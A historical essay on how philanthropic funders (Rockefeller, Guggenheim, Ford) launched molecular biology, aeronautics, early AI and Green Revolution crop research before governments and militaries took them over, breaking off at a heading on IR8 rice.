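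The Rockefeller Foundation funded the research group that became the Laboratory of Molecular Biology eight years before the Medical Research Council (MRC) did, but the MRC founded the laboratory itself. The group began with Max Perutz, an Austrian chemist who was using X-rays to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. By his own account for the Nobel Foundation, he lived on a Rockefeller grant from 1939 to 1945, with interruptions during the war, and then on a fellowship from the chemical company ICI. In October 1947 the MRC made him head of a new research unit in Cambridge's physics department, with John Kendrew as its entire staff. Watson and Crick joined the unit later. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology opened under that name in 1962, in its own building, and the MRC paid for it.

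The donors' association gives the equipment too much credit. The X-ray photographs that guided Watson and Crick came from King's College London, where the MRC was also paying for a biophysics unit. The MRC paid Crick's salary, and Watson held a fellowship from an American polio charity. Other funders were ready to support this work by 1953, but it's much less clear that anyone else would have kept Perutz's work going in 1939.

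Most of the other European countries with strong biology built something similar a little later. Between 1957 and 1962, biologists in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland pressed their governments and universities for institutes of their own. The French government made molecular biology a priority in its research planning around 1960, and an institute in Paris followed. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had become a biologist in America, helped set up a genetics institute in Cologne that opened in 1962. A laboratory for genetics and biophysics opened in Naples the same year, funded by Italy's nuclear energy committee and Euratom, the European atomic energy agency.

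These institutes offered the permanent jobs that biophysics had lacked in 1938.

### What the Nobel count can show

The strongest claims for the foundation come from organizations with some reason to make them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits it with "almost singlehandedly rooting" the field. An online guide for funders from the Rockefeller Foundation says that Weaver's network of researchers and his well-aimed grants launched it. The main evidence is a count of Nobel laureates.

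Rees traces the count to George Beadle, who identified 18 Nobel laureates between 1954 and 1965 whose work involved some aspect of molecular biology. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped 15 of them, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Weaver repeated the figures in his 1970 autobiography, and most later versions go back to Weaver.

The printed source is probably Beadle's chapter on foundations and modern biology in *U.S. philanthropic foundations* (1967), which Weaver edited. The book came out of a study by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which Weaver directed. The Sloan Foundation, where he had been vice-president until 1964, paid for the study. Beadle had shared a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work that the Rockefeller Foundation supported, so he was almost certainly one of the fifteen he counted. He knew the field as well as anyone, and these ties don't make his count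 wrong, but he was a grateful grantee writing for an editor who had run the programme.

*A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, a popular essay on Weaver, credits molecular biology with 18 Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965, but Beadle had counted 18 prizewinners, some of whom shared a prize. The Nobel committees gave only 24 prizes in medicine and chemistry in those years, and two of them, in 1962, went to five molecular biologists.

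Even if Beadle's figures are right, they could mean that the foundation caused the discoveries, that it was good at picking people who would have made them anyway, or only that it funded almost everyone worth funding. The third is plausible because the foundation had few rivals before the war and Weaver set out to fund the leading people. If the foundation had helped 80% of the able young scientists who were moving towards molecular biology, chance alone would put 15 or more of them among 18 laureates about half the time. If it had helped only 30%, the expected number would be five or six, and 15 would be remarkable. Beadle's figures don't include the share of these scientists the foundation helped, or how many of the people it funded discovered little.

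The essay defends the count by pointing to the 19 years, in answer to the objection that it's easy to fund winners who already have a track record. This is only a partial answer, because Nobel committees often honour work that is ten or 20 years old. For example, in 1936 Frank Blair Hanson, one of Weaver's officers, wrote in his diary that Beadle was a "man to watch", as DNA from the Beginning's *One gene makes one protein* shows (though it wrongly calls Hanson the foundation's president). That was 22 years before Beadle's prize, but only about five before he and Edward Tatum did the experiments that won it. Hanson judged well, but Beadle already had a track record, including well-regarded work on the genetics of eye colour in fruit flies.

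"Assistance" also covers very different things. The French biologist Jacques Monod, who shared the 1965 prize, went to Caltech on a Rockefeller grant in 1936 to learn fruit-fly genetics. His prize was for work on bacteria, most of which he did after the war. He would count towards the fifteen, and the 29 years between his grant and his prize would count towards the average, though it's hard to say how much the trip contributed to his discovery.

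Individual histories are better evidence than the count, because they can show who else was willing to pay. Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation's help from 1937 to the mid-1940s "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". Letters of thanks to patrons tend to be generous, but his claim is specific and plausible, because he was a theoretical physicist leaving Nazi Germany for a subject in which he had no degree, and few other funders would have taken him on. The foundation also supported Perutz through years when the MRC did not, and left the MRC with a group worth taking over. The evidence that the foundation made a difference is strongest for scientists like these, who were changing fields or countries during the Depression or the war, and weakest for established biochemists at good American universities, many of whom would have carried on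 with less equipment.

### Abir-Am's challenge

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the whole account in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s*, using three case studies. She argued that the foundation's policy was to move techniques from physics into biology, with physical scientists as the dominant partners. In her view this sped up the "molecularisation" of the life sciences, meaning that more and more biologists explained living things through their molecules. She did not think it directly created molecular biology as a discipline with its own problems and identity.

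Four historians replied to Abir-Am in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. John Fuerst thought much depended on how one defined molecular biology and what counted as a policy. Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed. Robert Olby defended Weaver's support for William Astbury and Linus Pauling. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques had been as central to the programme as Abir-Am supposed. Abir-Am answered all four in the same volume, under a title that set her approach against "apologetic history".

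The two sides were partly answering different questions, because "molecular biology" can mean a way of working or a discipline. The foundation clearly helped to spread the way of working, which used isotopes, centrifuges and X-rays. Much of the discipline, including its chairs, journals and institutes, came after 1950, and in Europe governments paid for most of it. The 1938 decision not to build up biophysics supports Abir-Am's case, since the foundation had the chance to create a discipline close to its own aims and declined.

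Her claim that physicists dominated biologists is weaker. Whatever Weaver intended, physicists didn't get far in biology on their own. At Utrecht the physicist Leonard Ornstein ran a joint project with Albert Kluyver, a microbiologist from Delft. Kluyver told a Rockefeller officer in 1935 that the two biologists had at first struggled in Ornstein's laboratory and the physicists had struggled with the biology, but that they now worked together very well. The project continued after the German occupiers shut Ornstein out of his institute in 1940 and he died the next year. A similar project at Chicago slowed down whenever it had no biologist, and one shared by Harvard and MIT suffered because it lacked an active one.

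In *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, the philosopher of biology García Deister (2011) thinks Abir-Am's criticism goes further than Abir-Am realised. On the usual view, molecular biology set out to solve problems that its founders had already defined, and the foundation matters because it paid for the solutions. García Deister argues that removing the foundation from the centre of the story means changing that view too. The test case is the operon, the model that François Jacob and Monod published in 1961 to explain how bacteria switch genes on and off. A bacterium makes the enzymes that digest milk sugar only when the sugar is present. Otherwise, a protein sits on the DNA beside the genes for those enzymes and blocks them.

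The history of the operon fits her argument. Monod had been studying how bacteria adapt to different sugars, and Jacob had been studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, they realised that one mechanism could explain both puzzles. Gene regulation became a central problem of the field largely because of their work, and nobody could have written it into a funding programme in 1932. But the double helix fits the older view fairly well. Geneticists already wanted to know what genes were made of before Weaver arrived, and X-ray analysis of large molecules was the kind of method he funded. So the foundation's apparent importance depends a good deal on which discoveries a historian chooses to explain.

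## Aeronautics and early artificial intelligence, two fields that passed to military funders, 1926 to 1974

The Rockefeller Foundation supported biology for nearly 20 years, but private funders supported aeronautics and artificial intelligence for much less time. The Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics spent about $3 million between 1926 and 1930 and then closed, as its founder had intended. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the summer workshop from which artificial intelligence took its name. The American armed forces later paid for much of the university research in both fields. Unlike aeronautics, AI had very few other customers.

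### The Guggenheim Fund

American aviation lagged behind Europe's after the First World War. No aircraft both designed and built by Americans had fought in the war, according to *Who Was Daniel Guggenheim?*, a profile from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. By 1919 passengers could take scheduled flights between London and Paris. In 1922 only five American universities taught aeronautical engineering, and only the University of Michigan and MIT gave degrees in it, according to the National Archives' *The New Frontier of Aviation* (2021).

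In 1925 New York University (NYU) needed about $500,000 to make a small aeronautics programme permanent. Harry Guggenheim, who had flown for the Navy, planned to take a letter about this to his uncles, but he first showed it to his father, Daniel, who had made his fortune in mining. Daniel gave the whole sum himself (Eberhardt and Komerath, *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics*, 2009).

In January 1926 Daniel Guggenheim wrote to Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, to announce a $2.5 million fund. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *$2,500,000 Fund for Promotion of Aeronautics Established by Daniel Guggenheim* reported that it was exclusively for civil aviation. According to HistoryNet, the family expected aviation to make its money by carrying passengers, but only once people believed that flying was safe. So Harry Guggenheim, who ran the fund, paid universities to train engineers and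 paid for demonstrations that might help create an industry to hire them.

Seven universities received money for schools of aeronautics. Eberhardt and Komerath give these sums.

| University | Grant | What it had already |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | $500,000 | A trial programme |
| California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | $305,000 | Special courses |
| Georgia School of Technology | $300,000 | No aeronautics |
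| University of Washington | $290,000 | Occasional courses and a wind tunnel that William Boeing had paid for |
| MIT | $230,000 | A degree programme |
| Stanford | $195,000 | Propeller research |
| University of Michigan | $78,000 | Its own department since 1916 |

The grants total $1.9 million, including the NYU gift that Daniel made before the Fund existed. Harvard, Syracuse, Northwestern and Akron received money for research centres. Most were institutional grants like those the Rockefeller boards were making at the time, and paid for buildings and wind tunnels.

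The Fund bargained with universities over its grants. Caltech asked for $500,000 and Stanford for $330,000, and the Fund paid both at the same time so that neither would take the other's students by starting first. The University of Washington first asked for $450,000, and got its building after the state agreed to pay for the equipment.

Connections to the board presumably helped. Robert Millikan of Caltech and William Durand of Stanford both appear in the Caltech archive photograph *Guggenheim Board for the Promotion of Aeronautics* (1928), and John Miller of Washington had been the board's secretary.

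In 2009 six of the seven universities still taught aeronautics, and Eberhardt and Komerath say that they generally ranked among the best in the country. That is weak evidence of the Fund's influence, because it mostly chose universities that had already made a start. Georgia is better evidence, because no university in the South taught the subject when Army officers attached to the Fund took the initiative in choosing Georgia. It very likely began teaching aeronautics because of the grant. The seventh university, NYU, had received the most money, but its administrators closed the whole engineering programme in 1973, during an economic downturn.

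In the best-known demonstration, in September 1929, Jimmy Doolittle, an Army pilot on loan to the Fund, took off, flew a short course and landed without seeing anything outside his cockpit. He relied on instruments and radio signals, with a second pilot aboard in case they failed. The flight was part of the Fund's project on flying in fog, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *Enabling Aeronautics and Commercial Aviation* credits it to the separate Safe Aircraft Competition, in which the Fund offered $150,000 in prizes for aeroplanes that could fly slowly and land in a short space. The Fund had also sent Charles Lindbergh round the country for three months in 1927, after his Atlantic flight, to show that aeroplanes could keep to a timetable.

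The Fund announced its last grants in October 1929, including $140,000 to the Library of Congress for books on aeronautics and $250,000 for an airship institute under Caltech's direction, as JTA's *$140,000 Guggenheim Fund to Congress Library* (1929) reported. Daniel Guggenheim added a final $500,000 to his original gift to complete the work, for a total of $3 million. JTA's *Guggenheim Aviation Fund Ends Work* put the total at nearly $5 million, and *Aviation Is Weaned*, an editorial in the magazine Commonweal, put it at $4 million. Both figures are probably too high, since the sum is only $3.5 million even with the NYU gift.

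The Commonweal editorial argued that civil aviation could now "fend for itself", and that $10 million would mean less to it than the Fund's money had earlier. Weaver reasoned similarly when he left biology in 1951. Unlike Weaver, Guggenheim had a real exit plan, because he had meant the Fund to be temporary from the beginning.

The stock market crashed the same week the last grants were announced. Aviation survived the Depression partly on public money. The Post Office paid airlines to carry mail, the Army and Navy bought aircraft, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal agency founded in 1915, ran its own research laboratory. NACA had even given Stanford $4,000 for propeller research before the Fund existed. The government had therefore been paying for aeronautical research for a decade before Guggenheim, so only university research can count as a handoff from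 philanthropy.

### From a wind tunnel to Army rockets

Caltech built its new laboratory around a ten-foot wind tunnel and brought Theodore von Kármán from Aachen, Germany, to run the laboratory from 1930. He was Jewish and would probably have had to leave Germany within a few years anyway, but he might not have gone to California.

Aircraft companies were involved from the start. Arthur Raymond, an engineer at the nearby Douglas Aircraft Company, taught a Saturday class on aeroplane design that von Kármán attended. Outsiders could also hire the wind tunnel, though a professor at Washington who wanted to test an invention thought the quoted price of $200 a day outrageous.

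In 1936 a group at the laboratory began testing rockets and became known as the Suicide Squad. Nobody at the Fund could have had rockets in mind when it paid for a low-speed wind tunnel. The Army became interested because heavily loaded aircraft needed long runways. The group became GALCIT Project No. 1, after the laboratory's initials, and developed rockets that an aircraft could fire during take-off, cutting the distance it needed by up to half. Von Kármán set up a company, Aerojet, to make them for the Army's air forces. In 1944 the Army also gave the group a contract for long-range missiles, and the project became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Frank Malina, an original member of the group, ran it in its early years and led the work on the WAC Corporal rocket. NASA took the laboratory over from the Army in 1958.

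The laboratory began with money for civil aviation, but 18 years after Guggenheim wrote to Hoover it was developing missiles. Military work also brought security rules. Hsue-shen Tsien had earned his doctorate under von Kármán in 1939 and helped design the laboratory's first supersonic wind tunnel. The government withdrew his security clearance in 1950, and in 1955 he left for China, where he led the missile and space programme.

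MIT's aeronautics department also did much of its work for the military after the war, when the university was the largest defence contractor outside industry. But other funders remained. Aerojet paid for the fluid mechanics and jet propulsion laboratory that Caltech opened in 1961.

### The Dartmouth grant

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, decided that machine intelligence was ready for a summer of concentrated work. He took the idea to Warren Weaver, who was still at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver had written a book on information theory with Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, one of McCarthy's collaborators. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing, Weaver and Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, were sceptical at first.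 Morison pushed for a wider range of participants. In September McCarthy and Shannon sent a fuller proposal, written with Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. It rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, and Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter of November 1955, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, Morison called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He wrote that his colleagues were very hesitant to risk a substantial amount. More than 30 years later, McCarthy (1987) recalled asking for $15,000 and doubted that the workshop had spent all of the $7,500. The archive's figure is more reliable because it comes from the foundation's own files. The grant was about as much as one of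 Weaver's biology projects had cost per year in the 1930s, when prices were roughly half as high.

Morison deserves more of the credit for the grant than Weaver, who was reserved about McCarthy's proposal and left Morison to act as he saw fit. FreakTakes cites the grant as a sign that Weaver had "spotted the computing wave", and Weaver had taken computers seriously for a long time. In the 1930s the foundation paid for Vannevar Bush's 100-ton mechanical computer at MIT, and in the 1940s it supported Norbert Wiener's work on feedback in machines and animals.

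The Rockefeller Foundation was probably not the first to pay for AI. The National Research Council says that philanthropy and industry funded the workshop and government did not. But RAND, a think tank that the Air Force had established, helped its own researchers attend. Two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, reported on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program, and the Air Force had paid for nearly all of it. The foundation came first only if the field began with the name "artificial intelligence". Even then, the foundation made only a single grant of $7,500, so AI is a much weaker example of a handoff than molecular biology.

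The research would presumably have continued without the workshop, perhaps under a name such as "complex information processing", which Newell and Simon used. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at MIT on a verbal agreement with Jerome Wiesner, whose laboratory had military funding. Wiesner gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in exchange for help supervising six graduate students. IBM brought McCarthy into its research laboratories after the workshop, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

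### ARPA's money

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office in 1962. Its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, argued that AI was key to better military command systems. He and his successors interpreted military usefulness loosely. The historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill wrote that the directors wanted "a contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military" (quoted in the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*).

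The office paid for Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. Project MAC had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of that, roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. That was about 100 times the Dartmouth grant. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory. In 1965 ARPA gave Stanford enough extra money for better computers and five large team projects. The office also supported the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built a robot called Shakey. Newell, who worked at Carnegie, later wrote that nothing like this had been "in our wildest imaginings".

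ARPA chose what to fund more as Weaver had than as the NIH did. A few officers picked people and places they trusted, gave them large sums and left them fairly free. This let a young field grow quickly, but a new officer could undo the arrangement, and the laboratories had few other sources of money. The National Research Council says that federal agencies supplied the vast majority of the money for university computing research. Even in 1984, ARPA provided about $78 million of the $106 million in federal spending on AI research, or nearly three-quarters.

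### The cuts of the early 1970s

Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme. Much of the money had previously come through larger projects like Project MAC. With its own budget line, AI research had to be justified to the Defense Department and to Congress. In the same year, with public anger over Vietnam growing, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the basic research the Pentagon could fund to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions.

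Accounts differ on how much funding American AI lost. *AI Evolution*, an article in Technology's Stories, says that ARPA began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s because the field's pioneers had not delivered what they promised. The National Research Council says that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", although ARPA now wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. The Council's account relies partly on interviews with leaders of AI centres and makes little use of funders' records. The centres that ARPA favoured may also have had an easier decade than the rest of the field.

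ARPA was starting new AI work at the same time. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to computers that could understand speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The $15 million total was five times what the Guggenheim Fund had spent altogether, though a dollar bought less than half as much as in 1929. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers reduced the aim to 1,000 words, a few speakers and a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest and may have met the target. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and some of ARPA's managers thought the programme had failed. ARPA dropped the second five years that Roberts had planned.

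In Britain, no private foundation handed AI over to the government, and funding was even more concentrated. In 1971 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. The largest group, at Edinburgh, included Donald Michie, AI's leading British advocate. Lighthill was an expert on fluids and, as McCarthy (1974) noted in a hostile review, claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He consulted several dozen specialists and worked on the survey for 39 days, charging £12.60 a day.

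Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw real gains in two of them, practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain and mind. The third part, robots and general-purpose programs, was supposed to connect the other two, and he thought it had achieved little. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities that a program must search can grow so quickly that even a much faster computer makes little difference. The council published the survey in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report*, with replies from four other scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

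The survey was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Agar also thinks Lighthill was applying his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Michie complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty, though Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field himself in 1964. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.

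Confidence in British AI did not recover for almost a decade, according to a preface to the online copy of Lighthill's report. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, where Michie had "moved to the sidelines". But in a review for the council that year, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had not been flourishing.

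Lighthill also influenced American funding. The Defense Department set up its own panel to assess ARPA's AI programme, and ARPA then moved money out of robotics. SRI, which had committed heavily to robots, suffered most.

### How many customers a field has

Speech recognition and robotics give a rough comparison of how fields within AI fared after a main funder left. When ARPA ended its speech programme, IBM and other companies continued the research for the eight years before ARPA returned to large-scale speech work in 1984. James and Janet Baker finished their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon in 1975, worked at IBM and then at a subsidiary of Exxon, and founded their own speech company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. Robotics had little other support, because hardly any company in the 1970s wanted a robot like Shakey.

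Aeronautics in 1930 was in a similar position to speech recognition, but more secure. If the Army lost interest in a university's work, the Navy, NACA, an airline or an aircraft manufacturer might still pay for it. This was partly because aeroplanes worked and were carrying mail and passengers before the Fund closed, whereas AI researchers in 1973 had almost nothing to sell. A field with a useful product attracts several customers, so AI depended on ARPA partly because it was immature, not just because it had bad luck with funders.

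The Guggenheims also deserve some credit for the demand for aviation, because they spent part of their money persuading passengers to fly. The Rockefeller Foundation, by contrast, paid for one meeting and then left computing to the military and industry. It is hard to say how much the Guggenheims' demonstrations achieved, because air mail was already growing, and even the admiring Commonweal editorial called that growth inevitable.

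ARPA brought new money to American AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Program, a ten-year, $1 billion plan that directed more than half of the money to industry. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and ARPA still provided about two-thirds of it.

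## Wheat and rice research under the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations, 1943 to 1968

The Rockefeller Foundation had been breeding crops in Mexico for eight years when Warren Weaver proposed in 1951 that it move its money from biology to agriculture. The biologists Weaver funded worked for universities, but the foundation employed the wheat and maize breeders in Mexico directly.

John Ferrell, of the Rockefeller Foundation's health division, lobbied unsuccessfully for a farm programme in Mexico throughout the 1930s. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* gives two reasons why the foundation changed its mind. The war forced it to abandon projects in Europe and Asia, freeing staff for work elsewhere. Mexico's new president, Manuel Ávila Camacho, also wanted to modernise farming, and the Roosevelt administration wanted Mexico as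 a wartime ally. Henry Wallace, the incoming American vice-president, who had bred corn in Iowa, attended Ávila Camacho's inauguration in 1940 and toured nearby farms. He told Raymond Fosdick, the foundation's president, that better yields of corn and beans would do more for Mexico than anything else. According to SourceWatch's wiki page *Timeline of the Green Revolution*, the Mexican government invited the foundation in, which may well be true, but Americans had already been discussing the idea for years.

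In July 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation sent three professors of agriculture on a two-month, 5,000-mile tour of Mexico. They advised "starting at the top and expanding downward", which meant sending a team of four specialists to do research before anyone tried to reform farm schools or advise farmers. Mexico had no academics with advanced degrees in agriculture, so hardly anyone could do the teaching or advising. In February 1943 the foundation and the Mexican government signed an agreement to start by controlling wheat rust, a fungal disease, and breeding better maize.

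The agreement created an Office of Special Studies inside the Mexican agriculture ministry. SourceWatch's *Office of Special Studies* describes an unusual chain of command in which the director, J. George Harrar, was a Rockefeller employee but reported to the Mexican minister. The government gave 150 acres at Chapingo, near Mexico City, for experiments. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Green Revolution* says the foundation spent $20,000 on an initial survey in 1943 and $192,800 the next year on a laboratory. The survey trip was in 1941, so either the date is wrong or the money paid for something else. The laboratory cost about three-quarters of what Weaver's 39 biology projects of 1934 would have cost for a year.

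Maize came first because Mexicans ate so much of it. Most American varieties failed in Mexico, so Edwin Wellhausen, the maize breeder, collected more than 800 Mexican varieties and tested them under different conditions. He got his first gains by giving farmers the best varieties from other regions. By 1947 the office had ten new varieties and was struggling to get them to farmers, so the Mexican government set up a Corn Commission, which rented land and multiplied the seed. Mexico became self-sufficient in maize the following year.

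### Breeding a short wheat

Wheat took longer. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, disease was destroying half of Mexico's wheat crop in the early 1940s. The worst disease was stem rust, which attacks the plants just as they ripen. Foreign varieties resisted it better than Mexican ones but ripened late. Norman Borlaug, a plant pathologist who joined the office in 1944, needed plants that combined the foreign wheat's resistance with the Mexican wheat's early ripening.

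A wheat flower normally fertilises itself, so a plant's offspring are much like it. To cross two varieties, a breeder removes the pollen-bearing parts from a flower of one and dusts it with pollen from the other. The first generation of offspring look much alike, but when they fertilise themselves, the parents' traits recombine and the second generation varies a great deal. Some plants resist rust but ripen late, some ripen early but catch rust, and a few have both good traits. The breeder exposes the plants to rust, keeps seed from those few, sows it and selects again. After several generations the offspring stop varying, and the breeder has a new variety. The Scientist's *Wheat Whisperer, circa 1953* includes a photograph of the widely differing offspring of one of Borlaug's crosses.

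With one harvest a year, breeding a new wheat variety takes most of a decade. In 1945 Borlaug began growing two generations a year by carrying seed between Chapingo, in the highlands, and Sonora, in the irrigated north-west, where wheat grows in winter. This "shuttle breeding" halved the time. It also weeded out wheats that flower only when the days reach a certain length, because they did badly at one site or the other. The remaining wheats were largely insensitive to day length, so they could later be grown in many other countries.

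The next obstacle was lodging, in which wheat plants fall over and much of the harvest is ruined. Nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat produce more grain but also grow taller, and a tall stem with a heavy head falls over. Borlaug searched the US Department of Agriculture's world collection for short, strong wheats without success. He then wrote to Orville Vogel at Washington State University, who was working with a short Japanese wheat named Norin 10. According to CIMMYT (2016), the international wheat and maize centre that grew out of the Mexican programme, a Japanese breeder made the cross behind Norin 10 in 1935, and an American government breeder later brought seed home from Japan. Two of its genes cut the plant's height from about 150 centimetres to between 60 and 110.

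Borlaug began crossing Vogel's lines with Mexican wheats in 1953. The first attempt failed, but repeated crosses gave short plants with stiff stems, more shoots and more grain in each head. In the photographed cross, the tall Mexican parent, Chapingo 53, supplied the rust resistance, so CIMMYT's claim that Norin 10 provided both resistance and shortness is doubtful. The first two short varieties, Pitic 62 and Penjamo 62, went on sale in 1962.

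The usual accounts give the short wheats too much credit for Mexico's wheat gains. Farmers could not buy a short variety until 1962, but the Rockefeller Archive Center treats these wheats as the last step before Mexico became self-sufficient in wheat in 1956. CIMMYT says that average yields doubled within seven years as the short wheats spread. Most of the gains before 1962 must have come from rust-resistant tall wheats, fertiliser and new land, much of which the Mexican state had supplied. Cerutti's *Trigo y revolución verde en el noroeste de México (1930-1970)* describes how state irrigation works in Sonora's Yaqui Valley greatly expanded the farmland of the north-west, where the wheat boom was strongest. The increases in national yield therefore reflect public dams and canals as well as better seed.

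### Mexico takes over the national programme

In its first 20 years the Mexican programme took on more than 550 graduates of Mexican agricultural colleges as apprentices and interns. The foundation sent over half of them to American universities for advanced degrees. On 1 January 1961 the government merged the Office of Special Studies with its own agricultural research institute to form the National Institute for Agricultural Research. The Mexican staff moved to the new body, which kept the experiment stations and most of the research plan. The few remaining foreigners became advisers or took posts elsewhere.

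The government took over funding research for Mexican farmers. The foundation had long expected to close its office and had planned its exit in advance, whereas Weaver planned his exit from biology only after public money had overtaken the foundation's. Robert Calkins, who had headed another Rockefeller board, said in 1951 that "the aim of those who help should be to make their help unnecessary". But Mexico was an easy case in some ways, because the office had always belonged to a ministry, the government had a research institute ready to merge with it, and the foundation had trained many of the people who would run the new one.

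The foundation kept working on wheat, however. In 1960 Borlaug made his first trip outside the Americas, a two-month tour of ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Drawing on his trip report, rediscovered in 2016, IFPRI's *The Role of the MENA Region in the Making of Norman Borlaug* (2017) argues that the tour quickly led to the first truly international crop research programme. The programme brought young scientists to Mexico for training and sent identical sets of experimental wheats to many countries, where researchers grew them beside local varieties and reported the results.

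Most agricultural scientists at the time doubted that one variety could do well in very different places. *Narratives around Wide Adaptation in International Wheat Research, 1960–1970* (Baranski, 2022) traces how Borlaug changed their minds through "a series of incidental connections and rediscoveries". His wheats performed consistently well in trials in distant places, and some outyielded popular national varieties in those varieties' home countries.

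According to an often-repeated account, Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, proposed an international centre at the 1960 farewell dinner for the Rockefeller Foundation's staff, saying he had just visited a magnificent rice institute in the Philippines modelled on the programme they were closing. The account must be partly embellished, since in 1960 the rice institute was a rented office in Manila and had no buildings of its own yet. In 1963 the Mexican government and the foundation did set up an international institute for maize and wheat, but it had disputes over administration and could not attract money. They reorganised it in 1966 as the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, or CIMMYT from its Spanish initials, independent of the Mexican government and with Ford as another funder. That is why some histories date the centre to 1963 and others to 1966. The Mexican government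 paid for research for its own farmers, and the foundations paid most of the cost of research for farmers in other countries.

### The rice institute

The foundation had first tried to get governments to share the cost of an international rice centre. Weaver and Harrar toured the rice-growing countries of Asia in 1952 and 1953, then argued for one central institute because the basic problems of rice were the same everywhere and one laboratory could afford better equipment and staff than any single country. They hoped the foundation would pay for the buildings and the rice-growing countries would share the running costs. According to *An Adventure in Applied Science* (Chandler, 1992), a history by the institute's first director, every government they asked liked the idea, but each said it could contribute only if the institute was in its own country. The trustees dropped the plan in 1954.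 When Robert Chandler went to Asia for the foundation the next year, his instructions were not to pursue it.

The Ford Foundation revived the plan because one of its own programmes had failed. Since 1951 it had paid for village development in India, where village workers encouraged farmers to use improved methods. Forrest Hill, a Ford vice-president and agricultural economist, visited and found that the methods did not raise yields, because fertilised wheat and rice grew too tall and fell over. He concluded that Ford had "got the cart before the horse" by paying to spread techniques before anyone had developed them.

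At a lunch in New York in August 1958, Hill told Harrar that someone should do for rice what Rockefeller had done for maize and wheat. "We have some money," he said. "You have experience." This account comes from Chandler, who was at the lunch and kept a diary. It is more reliable than the story Rockefeller Foundation staff used to tell, that the two men settled the matter on their commuter train, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Birth of International Agricultural Research Institutes in the Mid 20th Century*.

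The two foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in 1960 at Los Baños, beside the University of the Philippines' College of Agriculture. Ford paid for buildings and equipment, and Rockefeller paid the running costs, which the two shared equally from 1965. The college provided about 46 hectares for laboratories, fields and housing, and the university bought about 40 more with Ford's money. The Philippine government exempted the institute and its foreign staff from taxes. The table, calculated from Chandler's yearly figures, shows who had paid for IRRI by the end of 1968.

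| Source | Buildings and equipment | General running costs | Special projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $7.5 million | $2.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Rockefeller Foundation | – | $4.7 million | $0.2 million |
| USAID | – | – | $0.5 million |
| Others | – | – | $0.4 million |

The foundations paid about 95% of the total. That figure excludes the salaries Rockefeller paid its own scientists at IRRI in the early years, which Chandler puts at roughly $1.5 million, so the true share is slightly higher.

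IRRI had been looking for government money since 1963. In April 1964 Chandler spent a day going around the offices of USAID, the American aid agency, asking for help with general running costs, and everyone refused. USAID had long opposed paying for rice research abroad while American farmers had surplus rice to export. Its officials also thought that an institute with two rich foundations behind it hardly needed American aid. USAID's first grant, in 1965, was $360,000 over three years to study farm machinery. By the autumn of 1968 Canadian officials had agreed on a grant to IRRI, and the prime minister approved it, but politicians from the wheat provinces blocked it in Parliament. Canada had more wheat than it could sell, and they argued that Asians who grew more rice would buy less wheat.

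These refusals show that a government may decline to support research on a crop because its own voters sell it, a disadvantage of public money that the foundations did not share.

### How IR8 worked

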